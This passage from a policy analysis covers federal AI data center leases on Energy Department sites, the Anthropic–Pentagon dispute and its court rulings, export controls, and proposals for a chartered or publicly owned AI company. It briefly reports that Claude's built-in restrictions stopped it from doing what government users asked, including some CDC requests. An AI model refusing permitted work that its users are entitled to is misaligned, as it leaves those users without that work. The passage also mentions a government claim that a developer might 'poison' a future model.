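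It is unclear how much of the campus will be on federal land. According to Data Center Frontier, the federal permitting dashboard describes two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the department's site. A broader federal list gives about 2,700 acres, also private. OpenAI, however, says the project will use both private land and federal land that the department has cleaned up. If OpenAI trains its models in the buildings on private land, conditions in a federal ground lease might not cover that work.

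### Paducah

The closed uranium plant at Paducah is on a federal site of about 3,555 acres. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will provide all the funding for the data center project there, more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own the gas plant and batteries. Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the power agreement.

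The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but Tamborrino (2026) gives 2032 in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. Tamborrino puts the computing capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, and the rest of the 1.8 gigawatts presumably goes to cooling and other equipment.

Brookfield has not named a tenant. A cloud company might use the campus to run trained models for its customers, in which case no frontier training would happen there. If the department wanted special rules for training, it would have to put them in the lease before knowing who the tenant was, or keep the right to approve the tenant later.

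Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky thanked Wright for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." The announcement does not describe the commitment. It could be only the lease, but if it included federal loans or guarantees, the department would have more to bargain with than land.

### Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge

Savannah River is the most interesting site for the AGI forecast because the NNSA is the landlord. In July 2026 the agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The plan includes 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, with gas at first and advanced nuclear power later. The site already has a national laboratory and handles nuclear weapons materials, so it has experience securing sensitive work.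 If Amentum needs new permission before each phase of the lease, the NNSA could bargain several times.

The largest site is in Idaho, where the department offered about 44,000 acres, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Part of that land had already been studied for a group of small reactors, a project that NuScale abandoned in 2023. The department expected to select developers by December 19, 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025), but it does not appear to have announced any.

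At Oak Ridge, the department offered 95 acres near the national laboratory and 150 acres at the former K-25 site, partly inside a national historical park. It received proposals by the December 2025 deadline but is turning them down for now. Ben Williams, a department spokesman, told Pounds that officials had not ruled out data centers there. The only reason he gave for the change was the need to focus on other sites.

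The decision to set aside Oak Ridge suggests that working with scientists was not the main purpose of the land program. Perkins Coie considered the site well suited to technology partnerships because the laboratory and its skilled staff are close by, although the laboratory's research and safety rules would complicate construction.

### Military and Interior Department land

Trump also told the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases through competitions. The Air Force invited proposals by November 14, 2025, and wrote that it "cannot afford to disregard or discount the value of any asset," Perez reported for MeriTalk. The Air Force seems more interested in finding a use for spare property than in hosting a secret AI project, although a guarded base would be a convenient place for one.

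Biden wanted Interior Department land mainly for clean power plants that would supply data centers on other federal sites. Trump told the department to offer sites for the data centers themselves and for related infrastructure.

### What tenants owe the government

The Energy Department is offering the land "as is, where is", according to Perkins Coie. Tenants therefore take it in its present condition, which matters a lot on old nuclear sites. Developers must pay for the whole project at the other sites, as they do at Idaho, and tenants must arrange their own grid connections. In its solicitations, the department anticipates at least 10 years of operation.

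These solicitations do not commit the department to buying computing or other services. It could still become a customer later, which Perkins Coie found intriguing because some sites are close to national laboratories. But a laboratory would then be buying computing on the open market, as it could from any other data center.

At Paducah, the department can also use the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it lease property it no longer needs at facilities it is closing or reorganizing. The US Enrichment Corporation, which began as a government company, once leased both the Paducah and Portsmouth plants.

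The public descriptions of the two leading projects are much less demanding than Biden's order.

| Term | Biden's order | Portsmouth and Paducah announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Fair market value | No figure; SB Energy will also pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth |
| Models or computing for the government | Access to models for national security | None mentioned |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards | None mentioned |
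| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None mentioned |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Mostly gas, with batteries at Paducah |

The final leases may be stricter. Developers might accept better security, since they also want to keep spies away from their models. The leases are less likely to reserve computing for scientists. The department has publicized the jobs, cleanup money and electricity that the projects would bring, and it would have had good reason to publicize free computing too. The March fact sheet doesn't mention any, though it says the Portsmouth campus "could support advanced research" in fields such as fusion.

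The department's rights if a tenant defaults also matter, but it does not appear to have published final terms for either site. A landlord can normally end a lease if the tenant breaks it. At Portsmouth, that might return the land, and perhaps the buildings, to the department, but it would not give the government ownership of OpenAI's models. Closing a campus that supplies a region with jobs and electricity would also be politically difficult. Eviction is a strong threat against a tenant that stops paying rent, but it is poorly suited to influencing how a developer trains AI.

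### Local opposition and environmental review

Officials are using federal land partly to "overcome growing local opposition" to data centers, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Near Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane counties have adopted two-year moratoriums that do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national pause to set rules on pollution, costs and transparency. Department officials have not said whether any of this opposition influenced their decision at Oak Ridge.

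The sites' history adds to residents' worries. Seven of the 16 candidates are in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up the country's most contaminated places, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. At Paducah, the department expects cleanup, including treatment of a large plume of polluted groundwater, to continue until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If the campus opens on schedule, it will operate beside the cleanup for more than 30 years.

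The federal government can speed up its own reviews, but some approvals must come from the state. Portsmouth is in a federal program called FAST-41, which coordinates permits and publishes deadlines without waiving environmental law. Officials aimed to finish key parts of the review by late December 2026. But in July, Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. The state's power siting board must separately approve the gas plant and the transmission line.

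None of the projects met the goal of starting by the end of 2025, which supports Perkins Coie's warning about slow construction. The firm thought grid connections were the greatest risk for large new power plants.

The developers have responded to some of the complaints. SB Energy has promised to pay for the $4.2 billion of transmission work so that other Ohio customers do not have to. OpenAI says the Portsmouth cooling system will recirculate its water and, after the first filling, use about as much as an office building with a similar number of people. The two companies have also promised $80 million for local programs, about 0.25% of the planned spending on gas plants. At Paducah, NextEra plans to generate more power than the campus needs and send the surplus to the regional grid.

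Both projects follow Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data center companies promise not to raise other customers' electricity bills. The pledge is not binding, Tamborrino noted, so residents will depend on what state regulators put into the power agreements. The objection to gas is harder to answer because the two leading projects rely mainly on gas and Savannah River would start with it, even though the department said in its solicitations that it preferred innovative sources such as nuclear and geothermal power.

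### Whether the sites bring developers closer to the laboratories

So far these are mostly ordinary commercial projects on federal land. The two most advanced are at Portsmouth and Paducah, which have no national laboratory. Of the three sites that do have one, only Savannah River has a developer, which is still negotiating. OpenAI is the only frontier AI developer known to have leased space in any of the projects. Its research with the laboratories began before the Portsmouth deal and does not depend on it.

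The sites therefore support the skeptics' prediction that firms will stay independent. They are weaker evidence that the public is getting a bad deal, because the rents are undisclosed and the developers are paying most of the construction costs. If SB Energy pays a fair rent and helps clean up a contaminated site, Ohio could benefit even if no scientist ever uses the computers.

The land program does little to advance a national AGI project. The government could use emergency powers to take over a large data center on private land too, so owning the land would help little. Savannah River could be an exception if the NNSA required cleared staff, reserved part of the computing for its laboratories, or insisted on testing models trained there. The lease would then create a tie to the government that neither Portsmouth nor Paducah appears to have.

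## AI developers inside the laboratories, and the dispute with Anthropic

Leases on federal land have done little to tie AI developers to the national laboratories, but scientists' use of the developers' models there might do more. A laboratory that builds its work around one company's model could effectively become that company's partner, or it could replace the model, like any other software, when something better or cheaper appears. An unplanned test came in February 2026, when Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, a frontier developer. By October the company was back in the Genesis Mission.

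### The models in use

OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, at Los Alamos, presumably run from a copy of the weights on the laboratory's own machine.

Google DeepMind runs an early access program that offers AI tools for science to all 17 laboratories, according to Google Cloud (2026). Google has also suggested that the whole department use its Gemini for Government service as an AI "backbone".

When Trump gave his order, Anthropic's model, Claude, was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Axios gives no figure for how many Livermore employees relied on it.

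In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a tool to detect when someone is using AI to learn about nuclear weapons for harmful purposes, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The tool, which Anthropic calls a nuclear risk classifier, sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Neither side could easily build it alone, because the NNSA knows which details are dangerous but cannot publish them, and only Anthropic can add a filter to its own product.

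| Model or tool | Reach | Date | Purpose | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Researchers across the NNSA's laboratories | 2025 | Research at those laboratories | Venado, at Los Alamos |
| Google DeepMind's science tools | Offered to all 17 laboratories | Announced by July 2026 | Scientific research | Probably Google's cloud |
| Claude | All of Livermore; also Lawrence Berkeley | Livermore by December 2025, Berkeley by February 2026 | General help with research | No public account |
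| Nuclear risk classifier | Anthropic and the NNSA | August 2025 | Spotting dangerous nuclear questions | No public account |

The best public description of how a frontier model runs on government systems comes from the Pentagon, through Anthropic's lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin recorded facts that neither side disputed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users type. To improve the model, the company must train and deliver a new one.

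The laboratories' arrangements may differ. Where a model works this way, a customer in a dispute with the developer does not immediately lose the model if the license allows continued use, but it does lose access to the next one. That matters a great deal when models improve every few months.

### The December 2025 partnership

Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" with the Energy Department when the department released its 24 MOUs. The company offered Claude and a team of engineers, who would build AI agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. The work would cover energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. One idea was to have Claude search fifty years of the department's research for patterns that people had missed.

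Anthropic wrote cautiously that it "seeks to provide" these things and called later arrangements "potential". The news story *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech* reported more firmly that the company "will supply" its models. Anthropic's wording fits an MOU better, so the partnership probably contained few firm commitments from either side.

### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

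The dispute began at the Pentagon and was unrelated to the Genesis Mission. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for national security. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements.

That fall the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

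Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the first limit on technical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. The reason for the second limit was legal. The company believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Retired Air Force General Jack Shanahan called both limits "reasonable" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

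Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. The two sides also argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a real operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

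The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, later made the best version of the Pentagon's case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in missions that depend on its technology.

Each side had a defensible position, and they could have stopped working together. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Instead, on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

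Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The second threat matters more for the AGI forecast because in *AI 2027* the president uses the same law to take computing power from OpenBrain's rivals. Hegseth never carried out that threat, so nobody knows whether a court would let the government use the act to change the terms on which a developer supplies its model.

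### Trump's order and the Energy Department's response

Trump announced the ban in a social media post on February 27, about an hour before the deadline. Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to do so. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Energy Department began reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem. The NNSA also told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin did not name the projects in the ruling, so it is unclear whether the dispute over military contracts interrupted work on the nuclear risk classifier, which was meant to keep nuclear knowledge from people who might misuse it.

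The Pentagon found another supplier almost immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The second principle sounds looser than a ban on autonomous killing, and Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

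### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had labeled it a supply chain risk under two laws, sections 3252 and 4713. The section 3252 case went to Judge Lin in California, and the section 4713 case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

Lin acted first, issuing a *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) on March 26 that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 label. The injunction applied to 17 agencies, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* reported that the government told the court on April 6 that agencies had restored access to Anthropic's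 products and told contractors to reinstate its services.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that nine agencies, including the Energy Department, had acted unlawfully in cutting the company off. She considered the security argument weak. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model in use, and now argued that the company might "poison" a future one. Yet the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

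The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the section 4713 label. It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law was meant to cover, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

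The judges interpreted some of the facts differently. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems. She also considered Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had helped fix that problem.

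On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How Anthropic could return

The Department of Energy's June 8 list of partners did not include Anthropic, although agencies had been free to use Claude again since April. The department gave no reason. On October 8, less than two weeks after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic was among the 11 companies that made new commitments to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Wilkinson gives no separate amount for Anthropic.

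This looks contradictory until one separates the four restrictions.

| Restriction | Whom it affected | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban | Every federal agency, including the Energy Department | Lin blocked it in March and ruled for Anthropic in August |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Every company that supplies the military | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 3252 label | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
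| Section 4713 label | The Pentagon and contractors working on its systems | In force |

Only the section 4713 label remained, and it covers the Pentagon's purchasing, so the Energy Department could accept Claude for scientific research while the Pentagon kept it out of military systems. This is the likely legal explanation, but neither the Energy Department nor Anthropic appears to have given one publicly.

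Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic would have been a serious obstacle to the Genesis Mission if it had stood. The mission's partners include Palantir and RTX, which sell to the military and could not have worked with Anthropic on a joint project. Many other partners would also have had to choose between military contracts and working with Anthropic.

Lin did not require any agency to use Claude, so Anthropic's return also depended on whether officials wanted it back. National laboratories do some work for the Pentagon, and the surviving label might force a laboratory to keep Claude out of those projects even if it used Claude freely on others.

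### The export-control order

The Energy Department could accept Anthropic's models only if the company could offer them. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Anthropic may have had no quick way to exclude only foreign users. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

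The Commerce Department allowed the models to return on July 1 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The order was about foreigners, but it had also kept a leading American model off the US market for 19 days.

The legal basis was weak. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access does not count as releasing the technology, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden rule that Trump officials had rescinded in May 2025.

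Critics disagreed about the motive for the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic and were not seriously worried about the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the order to security fears. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later makes it more plausible that such fears were at least part of the motive, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration.

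### Access before release

OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The company objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but complied, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, Trump had told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify. The government could get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release.

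Trump ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" in the same order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out, however, that a compulsory system would need the classified test. Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a law to make the system compulsory, and that courts would soon stop an attempt to do so without one.

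That is probably right about the law, but informal pressure matters more than it implies. A court can stop an unlawful order only if someone challenges it, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. A developer that hopes to sell to the government, build on federal land and release another model in a few months has good reasons not to sue.

Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether developers could share their models with other governments.

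"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, although an ordinary license has published conditions and usually a way to appeal. The secrecy gives officials more freedom than a normal licensing agency has. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the broader pattern as a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

### Dependence without a merger

The AI developers working with the laboratories still look like replaceable suppliers. The Energy Department continued the Genesis Mission without Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google were already involved. Replacing a model is disruptive, however. Some NNSA work stopped, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems.

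In April, two months after Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use it. According to a Nextgov headline, parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the supply chain dispute.

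Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, but it stood to lose far more from other customers. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. The skeptics are right that the laboratories have little financial leverage over a frontier developer, but they tend to overlook the leverage that the rest of the government has.

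These powers also weaken the argument that national security will force a merger. Within six months, officials excluded one developer from military systems, took two of its models off the market and persuaded another developer to limit a release. They did this without owning shares in either company or managing its research. This is close to the "soft nationalization" some forecasters expect, although officials applied the controls much less consistently than those forecasters suggest.

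A joint body would not have settled the original dispute either, because shared ownership works best when the owners already agree on what the product is for. The Pentagon refused to let a private supplier have a veto, but a jointly owned company could give a veto to several private directors. On a board like COMSAT's, the president's three appointees could not have imposed "all lawful uses" on the other twelve directors. If the government had a majority instead, a developer with firm limits on military use might refuse to join.

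A joint body would make more sense for narrower tasks that need secrets from both the government and the developers, such as the nuclear risk classifier or tests of unreleased models. These tasks now depend on separate agreements that officials can suspend within days over an unrelated dispute. If Congress gave a small testing organization its own budget and duties, its work would be harder to interrupt, and the developers could remain competitors.

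## What a charter for AI would require

Energy Department officials could not create even a small joint testing company, let alone a COMSAT for AI, without a specific law. In writing that law, Congress would have to answer questions about ownership and control that the Genesis Mission's agreements leave open.

### Why an agency cannot create a company

The U.S. Code lets an agency "establish or acquire" a corporation to act for it only under a law "specifically authorizing the action." The rule goes back to the *Government Corporation Control Act* (1945), which Congress passed because agencies had been setting up companies to do government work, making the spending harder to monitor. States let almost anyone register a company by filing a few forms. The federal government has no such general law, so Congress charters each government corporation through a separate act, according to the Congressional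 Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations*.

The Justice Department applied the rule to a very similar case twelve weeks before Trump launched the Genesis Mission. In the CHIPS Act, which supports the American chip industry, Congress had told the Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor technology center and run it as a "public private-sector consortium". The department picked a committee, which picked trustees, who registered a nonprofit company in Delaware in October 2023 to run the center. The company, later called Natcast, was to receive up to $7.4 billion.

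The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) concluded that the Commerce Department had created Natcast illegally. Private citizens had signed the papers, but the opinion found this irrelevant because the department had picked the committee that chose them and had given them a 249-page guidebook with model bylaws. It also found that the word "consortium" in the CHIPS Act was too general to authorize a company, and that Commerce's power to make other transaction agreements was "the antithesis of a specific authorization".

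The Genesis Mission also consists largely of a consortium and other transaction agreements, and its legal basis is weaker than Natcast's was because it rests on an executive order rather than a law. The current consortium avoids the problem because its administrator, RTI International, existed long before the mission.

There is some reason to be wary of the Natcast opinion. Trump's officials opposed the company, which Biden's officials had created, and the office that issued the opinion had earlier advised, informally and with caveats, that the arrangement was legal. A later administration could take a different view. But the current administration could hardly use the same arrangement for AI after just declaring it unlawful for chips.

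Firms are still free to form a joint company themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel contrasted Natcast with a firm that had agreed to share earnings with NASA. Private investors had founded that firm without NASA's encouragement, written its bylaws and kept their own commercial interest in its work. Nvidia, OpenAI and Google could likewise found a company and then sign a CRADA with the laboratories. Gil could say publicly that he would welcome it, but he could not safely choose its directors or write its bylaws. The main reasons to want a charter are special privileges and public duties, and this company would have only those in its contracts.

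Congress can give specific permission, as it did in the CHIPS Act when it directed the energy secretary to establish a nonprofit, the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation. The Department of Energy's timeline shows that it launched the foundation in February 2023, appointed a board in May 2024 and found a chief executive in July 2025, almost three years after the law passed. COMSAT held its share sale less than two years after its own act passed. The foundation might be able to collect donations for Genesis research, but as a nonprofit it cannot sell shares.

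### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who plan research together also face antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, reduces that risk in two ways. Courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. And if the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a competitor that sues successfully can recover only its actual losses plus interest and costs, instead of the usual three times its losses.

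That is probably enough for joint safety tests or common data standards, but it is not enough for a merged AGI project. The act does not protect agreements in which partners give up their own research, except where they need such terms to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets. If OpenAI and Google promised each other to stop training separate models, they would have to defend that promise in court without the act's protection. If one bought the other, ordinary merger law would apply.

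Bostrom suggests that the government could agree to waive antitrust enforcement so that AGI Corp could buy its competitors. The Justice Department can decline to sue, but states and injured competitors can bring their own cases, so careful investors would want an exemption written into law. COMSAT had no such exemption, and in the 1962 act Congress required the company and its owners to comply with the antitrust laws.

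### What Congress would have to decide

Congress would first have to choose the company's purpose, because that determines how much of the AI developers' business it would need. COMSAT had one job, but a chartered AI company might test unreleased models, run shared computers, build scientific models or try to develop AGI. A testing company could manage with a few hundred staff and temporary access to each model, while an AGI company would need the developers' best researchers, their chips and their unpublished methods.

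COMSAT raised about $2 billion in today's money. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $850 billion, about 425 times as much. If OpenAI put its whole business into a new company in exchange for the half of the shares that COMSAT's rules reserved for the carriers, none of that half would be left for Anthropic or Google, and other investors would have to contribute another $850 billion for the other half. The firms are much more likely to contribute licenses, computing time or cash.

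**Board.** The number of directors the president appoints matters legally as well as politically, because it helps determine whether the company counts as part of the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, is part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though Congress had declared that it was not. The Court reasoned that Congress had created Amtrak by special law to serve public goals, and that the government kept permanent power to appoint most of the board. An AI company with three presidential appointees on a board of 15 would probably count as private. If the president appointed eight, the company might have to respect its customers' right to free speech when deciding whom to serve and what its models may write. Some people would consider that the best reason for a public majority, but a developer used to setting its own rules would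 see it as a reason not to take part.

**Existing models.** Congress could let the developers keep their models and license them to the company, but the company could then lose its main tool when a license expired. Congress could also buy the models, at enormous cost. If it took them, the Constitution would require fair compensation, and the courts would have to price something no company has ever sold outright. Starting from an open model would be cheaper and raise far fewer legal problems, but that model would be a few months behind the best closed ones.

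**Duties to outsiders.** COMSAT had to let all authorized carriers use its satellites without discrimination. Universities and start-ups would want the same promise from an AI company. Equal access was harmless for telephone calls, but it could be dangerous for a model that can find security flaws or help design a pathogen. The company would need the right to refuse some customers, and those customers would need a way to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic largely lacked one in their dealings with the federal government in 2026.

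### Bills in Congress

No bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 appears to charter a jointly owned AI company. The writer Ezra Klein has proposed a "public option", a model the government would develop itself to compete with private ones. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) objected that people are rightly skeptical of the government's ability even to regulate AI. Klein's proposal does not seem to have become a bill either. The closest bills deal with the Genesis Mission's legal status, research facilities or shares in existing firms.

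| Bill | Main effect | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| GENESIS Act | Gives Trump's Genesis order the force of law | Referred to the House Science Committee, December 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Creates AI testbeds with the national laboratories, and research prizes | Revived in the Senate, February 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act | Establishes a national AI research resource | Introduced in the Senate, April 2026 |
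| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Gives the public half the shares of large AI companies | Introduced in the Senate and sent to committee, June 2026 |

All four will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025), introduced by Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah, has one operative sentence, which would prevent a later president from canceling the mission by signing another order, as Trump canceled Biden's order on data centers. The bill provides no money and creates no company. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democratic ones.

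The two research bills have support from both parties, but that does not guarantee passage. AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors for the CREATE AI Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, but its sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defense bill after a few Republicans objected. One of the objectors, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). A charter would be much harder to pass than a modest bill about testbeds.

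#### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is the most ambitious. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million more, and every existing owner's stake would fall by half. The government would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

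A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors as it could on each company's board. These directors would be instructed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that hurt the other shareholders. COMSAT's public directors had no such instructions, which may be one reason they had so little effect.

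However, the bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic would share an owner but remain rivals. The bill would give the public far more power over AI firms than COMSAT's charter gave it over satellites, but it would rule out the merger that supporters of a national AGI project expect.

Sanders estimates that the fund could at first pay each person about $1,000 a year, or $340 billion a year for roughly 340 million people. Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's value each year, so the fund would have to hold about $6.8 trillion in shares, and the companies would have to be worth twice that. The bill also covers makers of AI chips and owners of AI data centers, which makes that total more plausible. Raising the cash would be harder, because the fund could not sell its shares and would have to rely on company dividends.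 Sanders conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors when Sanders released it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to committee.

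#### A smaller stake by agreement

Trump has shown interest in a gentler version. In June 2026 he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and the federal government already held stakes in Intel and IBM under him. His officials disagreed about what to do with AI shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go to Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. Trump had asked for a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported 16 months later that the fund still did not exist.

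Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced the bill. By July the company was in early talks about giving the government 5%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, but it would bring very little control. Even under COMSAT's voting rules, a shareholder would need just over 6.25% of the votes to be sure of electing one director to a board of 15.

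The offer is still a good deal for the public if it comes without conditions, since $42.5 billion is 17 times what all the Genesis partners have pledged. It might also be a cheap way for OpenAI to prevent a 50% tax. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a reason to favor it over Anthropic when awarding contracts or approving releases.

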